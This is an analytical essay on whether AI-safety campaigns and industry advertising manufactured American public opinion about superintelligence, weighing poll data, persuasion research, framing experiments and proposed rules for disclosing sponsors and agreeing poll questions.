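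The accusers could fairly point out that only 8% of Americans live near a data centre, according to Fortune. Most opponents must have learned about the problems from somebody else. That could be a campaign, but it could also be the local news or a relative who lives near a data centre, and pollsters do not ask where people heard about the problems.

### The comparison with China

David Sacks's own evidence was a comparison of China (83%) with the United States (39%). These figures match those in Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) for the share of people who agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The report took its figures from a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos.

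Two facts from the same source count against Sacks. The American figure had risen by four points since 2022, so on this measure Americans became slightly more favourable while safety donors were spending heavily. The American figure was also not unusual for a rich country, with Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%. Both countries have some AI-risk advocacy, and the protest group PauseAI began in the Netherlands, but neither has had a campaign on the American scale.

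The Chinese figure is also hard to interpret. Ipsos surveys people online, and it warns that its samples in China and several other countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. But Indonesia and Thailand came close behind China, at 80% and 77%, and government pressure is a less obvious explanation there. Optimism may therefore have more to do with living in a fast-growing economy than with the absence of campaigners.

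Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or excited about AI allows a better comparison. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked it, which fits Sacks's theory. But Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) shows that about half of adults in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, much the same as in the United States. There is no sign that American donors paid for a mass campaign in Italy or Greece.

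South Korea best supports Sacks's argument, because it is a rich democracy where only 16% were more concerned than excited about AI. But picking Korea or Italy can't settle the matter, because countries differ in their job markets, their trust in government and how much of the AI industry they own, and American warnings reach all of them through the news. The comparison does show that a public can become as wary as America's without a large domestic campaign.

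### The fears donors promoted and the fears people have

For years, donors warned mainly about extinction. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans now working on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their possible concerns, below job losses and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Extinction also came last in Social Change Lab's trial. If donors had taught the public what to fear, extinction should have ranked higher.

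Annenberg asked Americans about AI's effects in 13 areas and subtracted the share expecting harm from the share expecting benefit. Privacy scored lowest at minus 63 points, followed by children's safety online at minus 50 and jobs at minus 46. Only medical research had a positive score. The donations that Nirit Weiss-Blatt counted paid to publicise fears other than these leading ones.

By autumn 2026, however, fear of extinction was no longer rare. thezvi quotes figures from the pollster David Shor showing that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. This is consistent with Seismic, because people can think a threat is likely and still rank it below their other worries. Job loss was still ahead in Shor's poll, where 80% expected it to be widespread within five to ten years.

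Earlier polls used different questions, so they cannot show whether the belief spread quickly in 2026. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That figure cannot be compared with Shor's 64%, because it measures what voters thought the world should do rather than how likely they thought the danger was.

Comparing campaign messages with public fears has also become a weaker test, because campaigners have changed what they say. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 advertising led with jobs and family life, which people already worried about. When a campaign repeats existing fears, the resemblance doesn't show which came first. The campaign might strengthen those fears or only give people a slogan for them.

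### What happens when people hear the argument

An experiment that randomly chooses who sees a message can show whether the message changes beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments of this kind, and headlines about extinction shifted beliefs slightly, at least for a short time.

A study of a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 seems to show a much larger shift. The speaker was Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment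 rose from 50% to 70%.

That 20-point jump overstates the change. The survey asked people to choose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, so the median rose 20 points by moving up a single range. The mean rose by only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who could be matched across both surveys, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

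The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. If the pattern holds elsewhere, campaigns should affect the general public more than people who already follow AI, but 15 people at a book talk are weak evidence for that.

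There are stronger reasons for caution. The event had no control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed after an hour of talk about something else. The audience had chosen to attend and already put the risk at 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the matched results. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the answers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. They did not survey the audience again later, so their results don't show how long the change lasted.

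Research on political advertising gives a better idea of what a short paid message can do. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 randomised experiments. On average, an advertisement changed how favourably people rated a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one viewer in 20 moving by one point and the rest not changing. The effects were similarly small for Democrats and Republicans, and for attacks and praise.

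People may be easier to persuade about AI than about Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, because most voters had already made up their minds about the two candidates. A 20-minute video from a trusted presenter may also be more persuasive than a 30-second advertisement. The advertising figure could therefore be too low for AI, though it is unclear by how much.

### How many minds the videos could have changed

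A rough calculation shows how much persuasion would be needed to move national opinion. ControlAI's two best-documented sponsored videos had 3.4 million views together. Suppose that every view came from a different American adult, and that 5% of the viewers changed their minds:

- 3.4 million × 5% = 170,000 people
- 170,000 ÷ 270 million adults = about 0.06 of a percentage point

An ordinary national poll could not detect this. On the same assumptions, the 100 million views of Jacob Coxon's posts would have changed five million minds and shifted national opinion by about 1.9 points, which is still within the margin of error of many polls.

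Both results are generous. Some views came from abroad or from people who watched twice, and many viewers would have been worried already. The 5% is also a strong assumption, because a one-point move on a five-point scale usually does not take a person from one side of an issue to the other.

The 14-point rise in concern between 2022 and 2023 amounts to almost 38 million adults. If campaigners persuaded 5% of viewers, they would have needed about 756 million viewers to produce that rise, nearly three times the number of adults in the country.

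But counting views of a few videos leaves out the other ways a campaign can spread. Newspapers and broadcasters repeated Coxon's warning to people who never open X. *The AI Doc*'s trailer had 5.8 million views, and people who saw any of this may have told their friends. Someone might also ignore one video and change their mind after the tenth, but the calculation gives each viewer only one chance to be persuaded.

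A campaign may matter most when it persuades a few influential people. thezvi reports that Representative Greg Casar became worried about extinction from reading Soares's book, before the attack on Hugging Face. Casar later joined Bernie Sanders in proposing to ban superintelligence. Soares told New York magazine's Intelligencer that a meeting with one representative in Washington grew until about six had come by to ask questions. Six members of Congress are too few to change the results of a national poll, but their speeches and bills reach millions of people, who may adopt the views of a politician they trust.

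### The hack and the resignation

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and Coxon's resignation that September could have changed opinion without advertising. But neither event can explain why most Americans already disliked the direction of AI. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in June that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly and that more adults expected it to harm society than to help.

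The events seem to have changed how important AI is to voters. In June, AI was the most important issue for 1% of voters and the first or second choice for 4%, according to Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). That autumn, Shor wrote that the issue's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though it remained low. The attack had been public for weeks by then, so Coxon's resignation more likely caused the rise, though the attack may have made people more willing to listen to him.

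Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argues for this combination. Its author thinks earlier warnings had little effect, and that Coxon's caught on because the attack and OpenAI's advances in mathematics had made people more receptive. He considers the chance of total extinction too low to be worth discussing, so he has no obvious reason to flatter the safety movement.

He also thinks Coxon had help. Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out the same day. The author suspects Coxon told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to share his posts. He calls this "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, because nobody involved knew how far the warning would spread.

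Lichtenberg adds a less flattering explanation, a process that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it may start by chance, depending on something as small as who shares a post first. This would explain why Mrinank Sharma's similar resignation from Anthropic in February drew only about a million views.

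The idea offers some support to both sides. If small pushes can start a cascade, the friends and professional advocates who shared Coxon's posts in the first minutes may have mattered more than all the movement's advertising. But their earlier warnings had no effect, so the network also needed an audience that the attack, the data centres and three years of chatbots had already unsettled.

AI companies advertised their products throughout this period and their allies spent heavily on politics, yet the share of Americans who were more excited than concerned about AI fell by half between 2021 and 2026. This also makes it harder to argue that money easily buys support for AI, although the industry's messages may have prevented an even larger fall.

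### What the midterms can show

By the November 2026 election, distrust of AI was widespread among voters. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that about six in ten said the same in the AP Voter Poll, a separate survey of roughly 100,000 midterm voters. Two large surveys with different methods are unlikely to both be wrong that most voters held this view.

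They are much less informative about why people voted as they did. About a quarter of respondents in the AP poll called AI a "crucial" factor, while about nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major. In the CBS News (2026) exit poll, voters most often named the economy as their top issue, followed by the state of democracy. Inflation and an unpopular president are enough to explain a Democratic wave without AI.

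Data centres may have had more influence. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. The researchers in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics, and suggest that the issue helped Democrats. But many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, and voters who already liked those candidates may have adopted their view.

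Local ballots offer more direct evidence because people voted on the data centres themselves. By the researchers' count, voters approved 40 of 41 measures to restrict them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cautions in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or required approval for new sites. Residents had probably already organised in the places that held these votes. The results are good evidence that many communities want control over data centres, but people may vote against one because of noise, so the results don't show what voters think about superintelligence.

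Exit pollsters interview people once, after they have heard advertisements, news reports and neighbours' complaints, so the results cannot show which of these changed their minds. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements ran in only five states, so researchers could test their effect better by comparing how opinion changed there and in similar states without the advertisements, ideally using surveys from before the campaign began. If the Institute runs another campaign, it could choose the places at random and have an independent pollster measure the effect.

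## Whether the objection defeats the buy-in test

The symmetry objection weakens the public buy-in test but does not defeat it. If both sides mislead people, a majority is weaker evidence of what the public thinks. It would be worthless as evidence only if the campaigns had made that majority equally likely whatever people would think on reflection. The objection weakens the test most if "buy-in" means a simple count of opinions at one moment. A better argument for critics is that the test forbids superintelligence by default, so campaigners who want to block it have an easier job than those who want to win support for it.

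### The objection in steps

At full strength, the objection runs as follows:

1. A public majority should decide whether anyone may build superintelligence only if campaigns did not manufacture that majority.
2. Industry campaigns would manufacture support.
3. AI-risk advocacy manufactures opposition in the same way.
4. Therefore neither a majority for superintelligence nor a majority against it should decide the matter.
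5. A test that neither answer can settle is useless, so the law should not contain one.

The second premise is a prediction, and the third goes beyond the evidence on both tactics and effects. But step 4 would not follow even if both were true, because a majority can contain manufactured opinions without depending on them. Suppose 70 people in a town of 100 oppose superintelligence, and seven of them would change their minds if they learned who had paid for a video. Opposition would fall to 63, still a majority. To reach step 4, critics have to show that the majority would disappear without the manufactured opinions.

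Step 5 does not consider who would decide if the law did not require consulting the public. Company executives stand to profit, and legislators answer to voters who saw the same advertisements. If campaigning disqualifies public opinion on superintelligence, it should also disqualify the elections that put those legislators in office. Critics can reply that voters can remove a bad legislator after a few years but cannot undo a decision to build superintelligence. That difference justifies a more careful test, but it does not justify abandoning the test.

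Step 4 would also make the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence permanent, because if no majority counts, nobody can ever demonstrate the public support that the statement requires. Many critics would dislike that result. Those who want superintelligence built have to argue further that its builders never needed the public's consent.

### Hypocrisy does not excuse industry

A milder version of the objection accuses campaigners of hypocrisy, on the grounds that people who mislead the public may not complain when companies do the same. Suppose two butchers both use rigged scales. Either would be a hypocrite to report the other, but an inspector should still check both shops. Even if safety campaigners have deceived people, that does not entitle AI companies to do so.

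The accusation does require consistency. Anyone who defends Public First Action's right not to name its donors needs a further reason to condemn Build American AI for not naming its own. The accusation may also disqualify a particular organisation from running the deciding poll. But it does not count against the test itself, since someone who had never campaigned could propose the same condition.

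### What a majority tells us after a campaign

The objection is stronger as a claim about evidence. Suppose someone wants to know whether the public would reject superintelligence on reflection, meaning after getting accurate information and hearing both sides. A poll shows only that a majority says no today. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly this result supports the view that the public would also say no on reflection. It is the chance of a "no" majority today if the public would reject superintelligence on reflection, divided by the chance of the same majority if the public would not.

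The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The last column shows how confident a reasonable observer who began 50% confident that the public would reject superintelligence on reflection should be after seeing the "no" majority.

| Campaigning before the poll | Chance of a "no" majority if people would reject it on reflection | Chance if they would not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the poll |
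|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Fear only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Both sides | 0.8 | 0.35 | About 2.3 | 70% |

The one-sided fear campaign removes most of the poll's value. It triples the chance that a public willing to accept superintelligence would still say no, so the observer learns much less from a "no". But the result becomes worthless only at a ratio of 1, when a willing public is as likely to say no as an unwilling one. The campaign would have to raise that chance from 0.2 to 0.9. Persuasion research finds small effects, so there is little reason to expect a change that large unless opinion is already close to evenly divided.

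In this example, adding an industry campaign makes the poll more informative because it wins back many of the people whom the fear campaign alone would have persuaded. It also persuades some people who would reject superintelligence on reflection, lowering the 0.9 to 0.8. But more campaigning does not always help: if the industry's messages had lowered the 0.9 to 0.5, the ratio would have been about 1.4, slightly worse than after the fear campaign alone.

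The test requires a "yes" before anyone may build superintelligence, so what a "yes" would show matters just as much. If every poll produces a majority for "yes" or "no", the first row implies that a "yes" is eight times as likely from a willing public as from an unwilling one (0.8 against 0.1). After a fear campaign the ratio is still four, because people said yes despite the campaign. If only the industry campaigns, and this raises the chance of a "yes" from an unwilling public to 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.6. Defenders of the test who worry about manufactured support and critics who worry about manufactured opposition share a concern that campaigns make polls weaker evidence of what the public wants.

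Repeating a poll would not correct for a campaign's influence, because the same advertisements may have affected the answers each time. Ten polls taken after the same campaign are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence.

### A test that forbids by default

The critics' best point is that campaigners can block superintelligence by manufacturing just enough fear to prevent public buy-in, whereas industry has to manufacture enough support to win that buy-in. This would be true even if both campaigns were equally rich and equally dishonest.

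The Statement sets no figure, but suppose the law required 60% support to lift the ban. If 62% would support superintelligence on reflection, a fear campaign that lowered support by three points would keep the ban in place. If only 45% would support it, the industry would have to manufacture another 15 points. Undecided people also count against lifting the ban, so a fear campaign can succeed by leaving enough people unsure, without convincing anyone that superintelligence is bad.

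Defenders reply that a fear campaign that wrongly blocks superintelligence does less harm than an industry campaign that wrongly wins approval, because the public can reconsider a block the next year, while nobody may be able to undo what follows approval. Someone who thinks that building superintelligence without real consent would be nine times as bad as wrongly waiting should want to be at least 90% sure of that consent. Starting from 50% confidence, a "yes" majority raises it to 89% if there was no campaigning and to about 76% after a two-sided campaign, so neither majority is enough. Someone who thinks the mistake is only twice as bad needs only 67% confidence, and either majority would be enough. The case for forbidding by default therefore depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

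The public's answer decides the matter only after scientists have agreed that superintelligence is safe and controllable. Extinction should no longer be the main concern by then, which weakens the reply that appeals to irreversible harm. But Hardin also lists economic displacement and the loss of civil liberties among the dangers. A machine that obeyed its owner perfectly could still put most people out of work, or give its owner more power than any government could check. These changes would be hard to reverse, and they would affect people who had voted no.

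The critics reply that waiting also causes irreversible harm. A patient who dies of cancer a year before superintelligence would have found a cure gains nothing from next year's vote. Andrew Ng makes the same point in his comparison with nuclear power. A rival country might also build superintelligence without asking its public. Although the chance to vote again is a good defense of a one-year delay, it is a poor defense of a delay that lasts thirty years.

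Supporters of the ban hope to avoid much of this loss by using less powerful AI. Hardin says AI tools could fuel "a pro-human AI renaissance" and help with the most pressing problems. Such tools would prevent the loss only to the extent that they can do what superintelligence would do. If they could cure nearly as many diseases, people would lose little by waiting for superintelligence, or even by giving it up altogether. If superintelligence could do far more, people would lose more without it, and its arrival would probably also disrupt more lives.

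Consent offers a different defence of the default, because deception can invalidate consent that someone gave but can't create consent that she withheld. Suppose a developer wants to buy a woman's house, and a neighbour frightens her into refusing with a false story about the developer. He can correct the story and make another offer, but he may not take the house. If he had lied to get her signature, she could have the sale cancelled.

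The comparison works only if the public has a right to refuse superintelligence, as the woman has a right to keep her house. Critics can deny that the public has this right, since companies do not normally need a majority's permission to develop a product. Defenders answer that most products do not endanger or transform the lives of people who never buy them. The two sides disagree about who owes whom a justification, and they would still disagree if every campaign were honest.

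Changing the default would not make the test neutral either. If the law allowed superintelligence unless a majority objected, an industry campaign could win by confusing people. Any default favours one side when the public is divided or unsure, so the test's supporters should defend their choice of default openly rather than call the test neutral.

### Does the public have a will to distort?

The likelihood example assumes there is a fact about what the public would think on reflection. The economist Joseph Schumpeter doubted this. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (2006, first published in 1942), he argued that political groups can shape and even create the will of the people, and that the result is largely "not a genuine but a manufactured will". He included both people with an economic interest and "idealists of one kind or another" among these groups, and thought the difference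 between them did not matter to his argument. He therefore stated much of the symmetry objection decades before anyone campaigned about superintelligence.

His reason was that people judge best when they experience the results of their choices. A beautiful woman in an advertisement cannot keep a bad cigarette selling forever, because smokers try it. Voters cannot easily try out most major political decisions, and even when they can, the effects are harder to interpret. He made an exception for local matters, which a grocer or a workman can judge from daily life. By this standard, opinions on a noisy data centre nearby should be fairly reliable, while those on superintelligence should be among the least reliable.

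But only part of Schumpeter's case concerns campaigns. Piano (2018) distinguishes three reasons why he denied that a people's will could express itself: collective thought is emotional, public affairs lie too far from voters' experience, and outsiders constantly threaten to manufacture opinion. A ban on all political advertising would address only the third. Schumpeter writes that people would tend to follow prejudice and impulse even if no group tried to influence them. A critic who relies on him therefore can't blame safety donors for spoiling a judgement that would otherwise have been sound.

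Schumpeter also concedes that a genuine will is hard to distinguish from a manufactured one. He notes that a person's desire for shoes may be partly the result of years of advertising but is still genuine today. A fear that began with a sponsored video could likewise be genuine. He accepts that people often reach sensible opinions given enough time, although events may move too quickly for that. He argues mainly from observation and comparisons with advertising, not from measurements of how much campaigns change opinion.

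He concluded that democracy is best understood as a competition between leaders for votes, not as a way for the people to decide issues. On that view, an elected legislature should decide about superintelligence, and a majority in a poll should have no special authority. This is a serious argument against the public buy-in test, but it does not help anyone who claims public support for building superintelligence.

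The political scientist Lisa Disch draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar facts. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), she writes that researchers expect democratic governments to respond to preferences people already have, but then find that those preferences depend on the political context. Disch blames the expectation rather than the public. In her view, representatives help to create the groups they represent, rather than simply passing on the demands of groups that already exist. Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022) introduces her as someone who sees representation as "the catalyst for popular mobilization".

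Suppose the tenants of a building are all cold in winter, and each blames her own windows. One tenant calls a meeting and argues that the landlord should replace the boiler. By the end of the evening, the tenants have formed a group and made a demand that nobody had made that morning. The organiser helped produce their opinion but did not fake it. On this view, showing that safety campaigners mobilised people against superintelligence is no criticism of them, and the same is true of industry groups that mobilise people in favour of American AI.

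Disch still needs a way to tell acceptable mobilisation from manipulation, and proposes reflexivity, which is roughly how far a political system draws out and responds to objections from the people whom representatives claim to speak for. This standard explains what was wrong with "Michael Chen", the invented reporter who wrote to Nathan Calvin. Nobody can challenge the motives or record of a reporter who doesn't exist. Hidden sponsors create a similar problem, since people cannot object to an influence they do not know about.

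Reflexivity is harder to measure than a majority, and a rich organisation could stage the objections as well as the support. Even so, Disch better explains why an opinion's origin in a campaign does not discredit it. Schumpeter's argument still supports one warning, that the public cannot try out superintelligence and then correct its mistake.

### When people hear both sides

Researchers have studied part of this disagreement through framing effects, which are changes in people's stated opinions caused by how an issue is described. Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people judge differently depending on whether they hear about free speech or public safety. Some scholars take such effects as proof that citizens are incompetent. Druckman quotes the political scientist John Zaller's observation that people sometimes discuss framing as though it would not happen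 in a healthy democracy.

Many early experiments resembled a one-sided campaign, so they could not show what happens when opponents answer each other. Druckman and Nelson (2003) point out in *Framing and Deliberation* that nearly all of them gave each participant one frame and then asked for an opinion, with no chance to discuss it or hear anything else.

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault changed this in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004). In one experiment, they asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. When the question stressed free speech, 85% were in favour, but when it stressed the risk of violence, only 45% were. Other participants heard both considerations, and their answers followed their own principles more closely than the answers of people who had heard only the consideration that conflicted with their principles.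 Hearing the opposing argument seems to have helped them recognise which side they were on rather than confusing them.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman went further in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They tested adults and students on two issues, an extremist group's rally and limits on urban growth, and varied how many frames participants read and how persuasive those frames were. Competition changed the influence of framing but did not remove it, and a frame's quality mattered more than how often people saw it. This is mildly reassuring about well-funded campaigns, because they can repeat a weak argument many times without gaining much.

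"Quality" here meant persuasiveness, which the researchers measured by asking other people to rate the arguments beforehand. A persuasive argument can still be false, so the result doesn't show that the public would reject a vivid lie. Chong and Druckman have themselves warned that strong frames may rest on exaggeration or play on people's fears.

Conversation can also help. Druckman and Nelson found that framing effects disappeared when people who had read different frames talked to each other, but persisted when everyone in the group had read the same one. A national debate with two well-funded sides can still resemble the same-frame groups if fans of one YouTube channel hear only about extinction and followers of another influencer hear only about China.

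The order in which people hear opposing campaigns can also affect the result, which is a problem for a test that relies on those campaigns cancelling out. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) summarise earlier research as showing that people usually give more weight to the latest message, so whoever dominates the end of a debate has the advantage. In their own experiment on health care, however, participants who could choose what to read tended to keep the opinion they had formed from the first frame and to reject later ones.

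The larger limit is that these experiments concerned familiar values. Most people already have some view about free speech or public order, so a balanced debate can remind them of it. They may have no settled principle for judging a machine more capable than all of humanity. The experiments also did not test invented reporters or secret sponsors. They are good reason to expect that two open campaigns will inform people better than one, which is the direction assumed in the likelihood example. They don't show how large the improvement would be for superintelligence, or whether two deceptive campaigns would produce any.

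### Three meanings of buy-in

The force of the objection depends on what "strong public buy-in" means in the Statement. If it means a headcount, the public has consented once enough people say yes in a poll or a vote. This version is easy to check, but it is the most vulnerable to the objection. A campaign that briefly shifts opinion by a few percentage points can change the outcome, and a view formed that morning from a fake account counts as much as one held for years. A large and stable majority would be safer than a narrow one, because a campaign would have to mislead many more people to reverse it.

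Buy-in could instead mean that people still support superintelligence after learning who paid for the messages they heard and listening to the best case against it. This standard would exclude much manufactured opinion almost by definition. Mansbridge (2003) proposes a related shift in *Rethinking Representation*, where she argues that several kinds of representation should be judged by the quality of deliberation rather than by adding up preferences.

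The objection still partly holds here. Somebody has to choose the challenges, and a sponsor who chose weak ones could make almost any opinion look robust. Opinions can also survive for bad reasons. In the health care experiment, the participants who clung to their first frame had stable opinions partly because they avoided information that might have changed them. Opposition to superintelligence deserves the same scrutiny, because a frightened person may hold her view just as stubbornly.

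On another reading, buy-in means a fair procedure. The public's decision has authority because people could speak, hear the arguments and vote under rules that applied to everyone, whether or not the result reveals an underlying will. Schumpeter's doubts about the popular will therefore do little to weaken this version. The symmetry objection becomes an accusation that both sides broke the rules. Even if their violations happen to cancel out, the procedure is still unfair, and the remedy is to enforce the rules and decide again rather than abandon the buy-in test.

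The critics' point about the default also applies to rerunning an unfair vote. When officials throw out a vote on superintelligence, the prohibition stays in force until the next one. Campaigners who want to block superintelligence could therefore gain from cheating even if they were caught, because the ban would last another year, while companies that cheated to win approval would gain nothing from an invalid result. Unless the penalty for cheating went beyond cancelling the vote, campaigners would have less reason than companies to follow the rules, even if the rules treated both sides alike on paper.

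## What a standard fair to both sides would require

A fair test of public buy-in needs rules that apply to both AI companies and safety campaigners and are hard for either side to evade. Existing codes for advertisers and pollsters contain several of these rules, but they have gaps. Under a standard that filled those gaps, anonymous donations would fail on both sides, and so would one industry influencer's post as it first appeared. The safety groups' paid videos can't be judged yet because it is unclear whether they named their sponsors.

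### Naming sponsors and donors

Anyone who takes money to discuss AI policy should name the sponsor in the post or video itself, and the sponsor should name its large donors, so that people can allow for their interests. A committee's name alone is not enough, because few viewers would connect it with AI, and the advertisement may not mention AI either. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an advertisement from Think Big that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another AI-funded advertisement that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

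US rules on product advertising come closest to what a fair standard would require. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), a disclosure must be "difficult to miss", so a note on an influencer's profile page does not count. Agencies can be liable as well as sponsors. The rules also cover gifts given without conditions. In one example from the Federal Trade Commission (2025), a manufacturer gives a woodworker a lathe, only hoping that he will mention it. If he praises the lathe in his videos, he should tell viewers that the manufacturer gave it to him. By the same reasoning, creators on a Frame Fellowship or a grant from the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* should say so in their videos about AI.

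But these rules are about selling things, and copying them unchanged could favour safety campaigners. The guides count an industry as a product, so paid praise for American AI might qualify as an endorsement. A paid warning about AI probably would not, because an endorsement has to promote something. Under the guides, fake bad reviews that an exterminator buys about his rivals are not endorsements, though they can still be illegally deceptive. A fair rule would cover paid messages for and against AI, whether or not the sponsor sells anything.

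The gap in election law is bigger. The FEC requires disclaimers on many online political ads, but not on posts that a political group pays someone to create or share. Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) asks the FEC to end this exemption. The FEC reasoned in 2006 that the public would learn of payments to bloggers from campaigns' spending reports, but those reports now often name only an agency. In 2024, for example, the Biden/Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to one influencer agency, and the report doesn't show which posts the money bought.

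Two FEC commissioners regretted the exemption. Weintraub and Broussard (2023) pointed out in *Statement of Commissioners Ellen L. Weintraub and Shana M. Broussard* that influencers must tell their followers when they are paid to endorse toothpaste, but not when they are paid to endorse a candidate. According to Tech Policy Press, the commission reasoned that paid influencers are individuals expressing themselves. Axios reported in *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) that some people saw the decision as a victory for free speech.

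Ending the exemption would not be enough, because most videos about superintelligence mention no candidate and election law barely covers them. The U.S. Senate's *PAID Act* (2026), a bill on paid political posts, would make political committees tell the people they pay about the disclosure requirement, but it exempts some posts by a committee's own employees. A standard for AI campaigns should not include a broad exemption of that kind, because either side could then avoid disclosure by hiring a popular creator instead of paying for each video.

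Disclosure has drawbacks. A California creator told Fortune (2026) that a state bill on paid political posts could be an unfair burden on people trying to make a living. A one-line label written by the sponsor would keep that burden small. Donors have a stronger objection, because publicity can expose them to retaliation. In 1958 the US Supreme Court let the civil rights group NAACP keep its membership list from the state of Alabama for this reason. A threshold such as $10,000 would protect most supporters while revealing the donors who can pay for a national campaign.

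Large donors could still conceal their role by giving through a second non-profit, so sponsors would have to name the original source of the money. Outside investigators can't be relied on to find it. Urban Legend appeared to change its system after the Midas Project told it what the project had learned from the company's tracking links, according to Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China*.

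### One rule for counting money

Each side can make itself look poorly funded by choosing what to count. A fair ledger would count each payment once, when it buys persuasion about AI, and would record both the message and the donor's business. If an AI company paid $1 million for advertisements in favor of mandatory safety tests, the ledger would list that payment both as spending for regulation and as money from an AI company, so nobody would have to assign a company like Anthropic to one side.

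The ledger also has to be timely. Transformer notes that a 501(c)(4) doesn't have to disclose how much it has raised or spent until it files an annual report with the tax authorities, which could be months after the public has decided. Monthly reports would fix this delay.

Both sides could still label spending on persuasion as something else. A company could record the cost of a free AI course for teachers as marketing, and a safety group could record the cost of a summer school as education. The content of each program should determine how its cost is classified. If the course argues that AI needs fewer laws, or the summer school argues that nobody should build superintelligence, its cost should count as spending on persuasion.

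### Poll questions that opponents have agreed

The best existing rules for polls are in the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). The code requires researchers to name the sponsor and, if different, the original funder. They must also publish the exact wording of the questions they report, along with any earlier material likely to have influenced the answers. The code bars them from describing AI-generated answers as a poll, which is useful here because an AI company could cheaply simulate thousands of voters.

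The main gap is timing, because the disclosures come out with the results. A sponsor could ask 20 questions and report only the four that helped it. The code requires a balanced account of the results, but outsiders can't check the balance without seeing the unreported questions. The code also doesn't require pollsters to publish questions in advance or agree them with the sponsor's opponents.

Psychologists who disagree sometimes design a study together with the help of an arbiter, a method called adversarial collaboration. In a study published in 2001, Barbara Mellers arbitrated between Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman, who disagreed partly about how people understood the word "and" in a question. Hertwig and Kahneman agreed on the experiments but interpreted the results differently, so the method can produce a fair question even when the two sides still disagree about the answer.

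A group that wants superintelligence built and a group that wants it banned would write the questionnaire together and publish it before the first interview. If they could not agree by a deadline, the pollster would give each side's version to a random half of the sample and report both results. Without a deadline, supporters of the ban could keep it in force by prolonging disputes over minor wording.

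Either side might also test wordings in private and then insist on the one that favored it most. To discourage this, sponsors would have to register every poll they ran on the subject, including those whose results they didn't like.

### Checking whether opinions survive

A pollster could find out how many opinions depend on hidden sponsors or one-sided messages by randomly dividing people into four groups, as in this table of invented results.

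| Learns who paid for both campaigns | Hears both sides' best case | Would allow superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 62% |
| Yes | No | 58% |
| No | Yes | 57% |
| Yes | Yes | 54% |

If the law required 60% support, the figure in the first row would be enough, but the figure in the last row is the one that should count. The second row shows how much the sponsors' names matter on their own. The groups would have to be large, because with 1,000 people in each, chance alone could produce a gap of about four points. With 4,000, it would rarely produce a gap much larger than two. Pollsters should also ask the same people again some months later, in case the effect fades.

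Each side should write its own best case, because its opponent might write a weak one. Listing donors fairly is harder, because some people will reject a sound argument if they dislike the billionaire funding it. AAPOR lets researchers withhold information from respondents, such as a sponsor's name, if it could bias their answers. Showing both sides' donors in the same format reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

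### Fixing the threshold in advance

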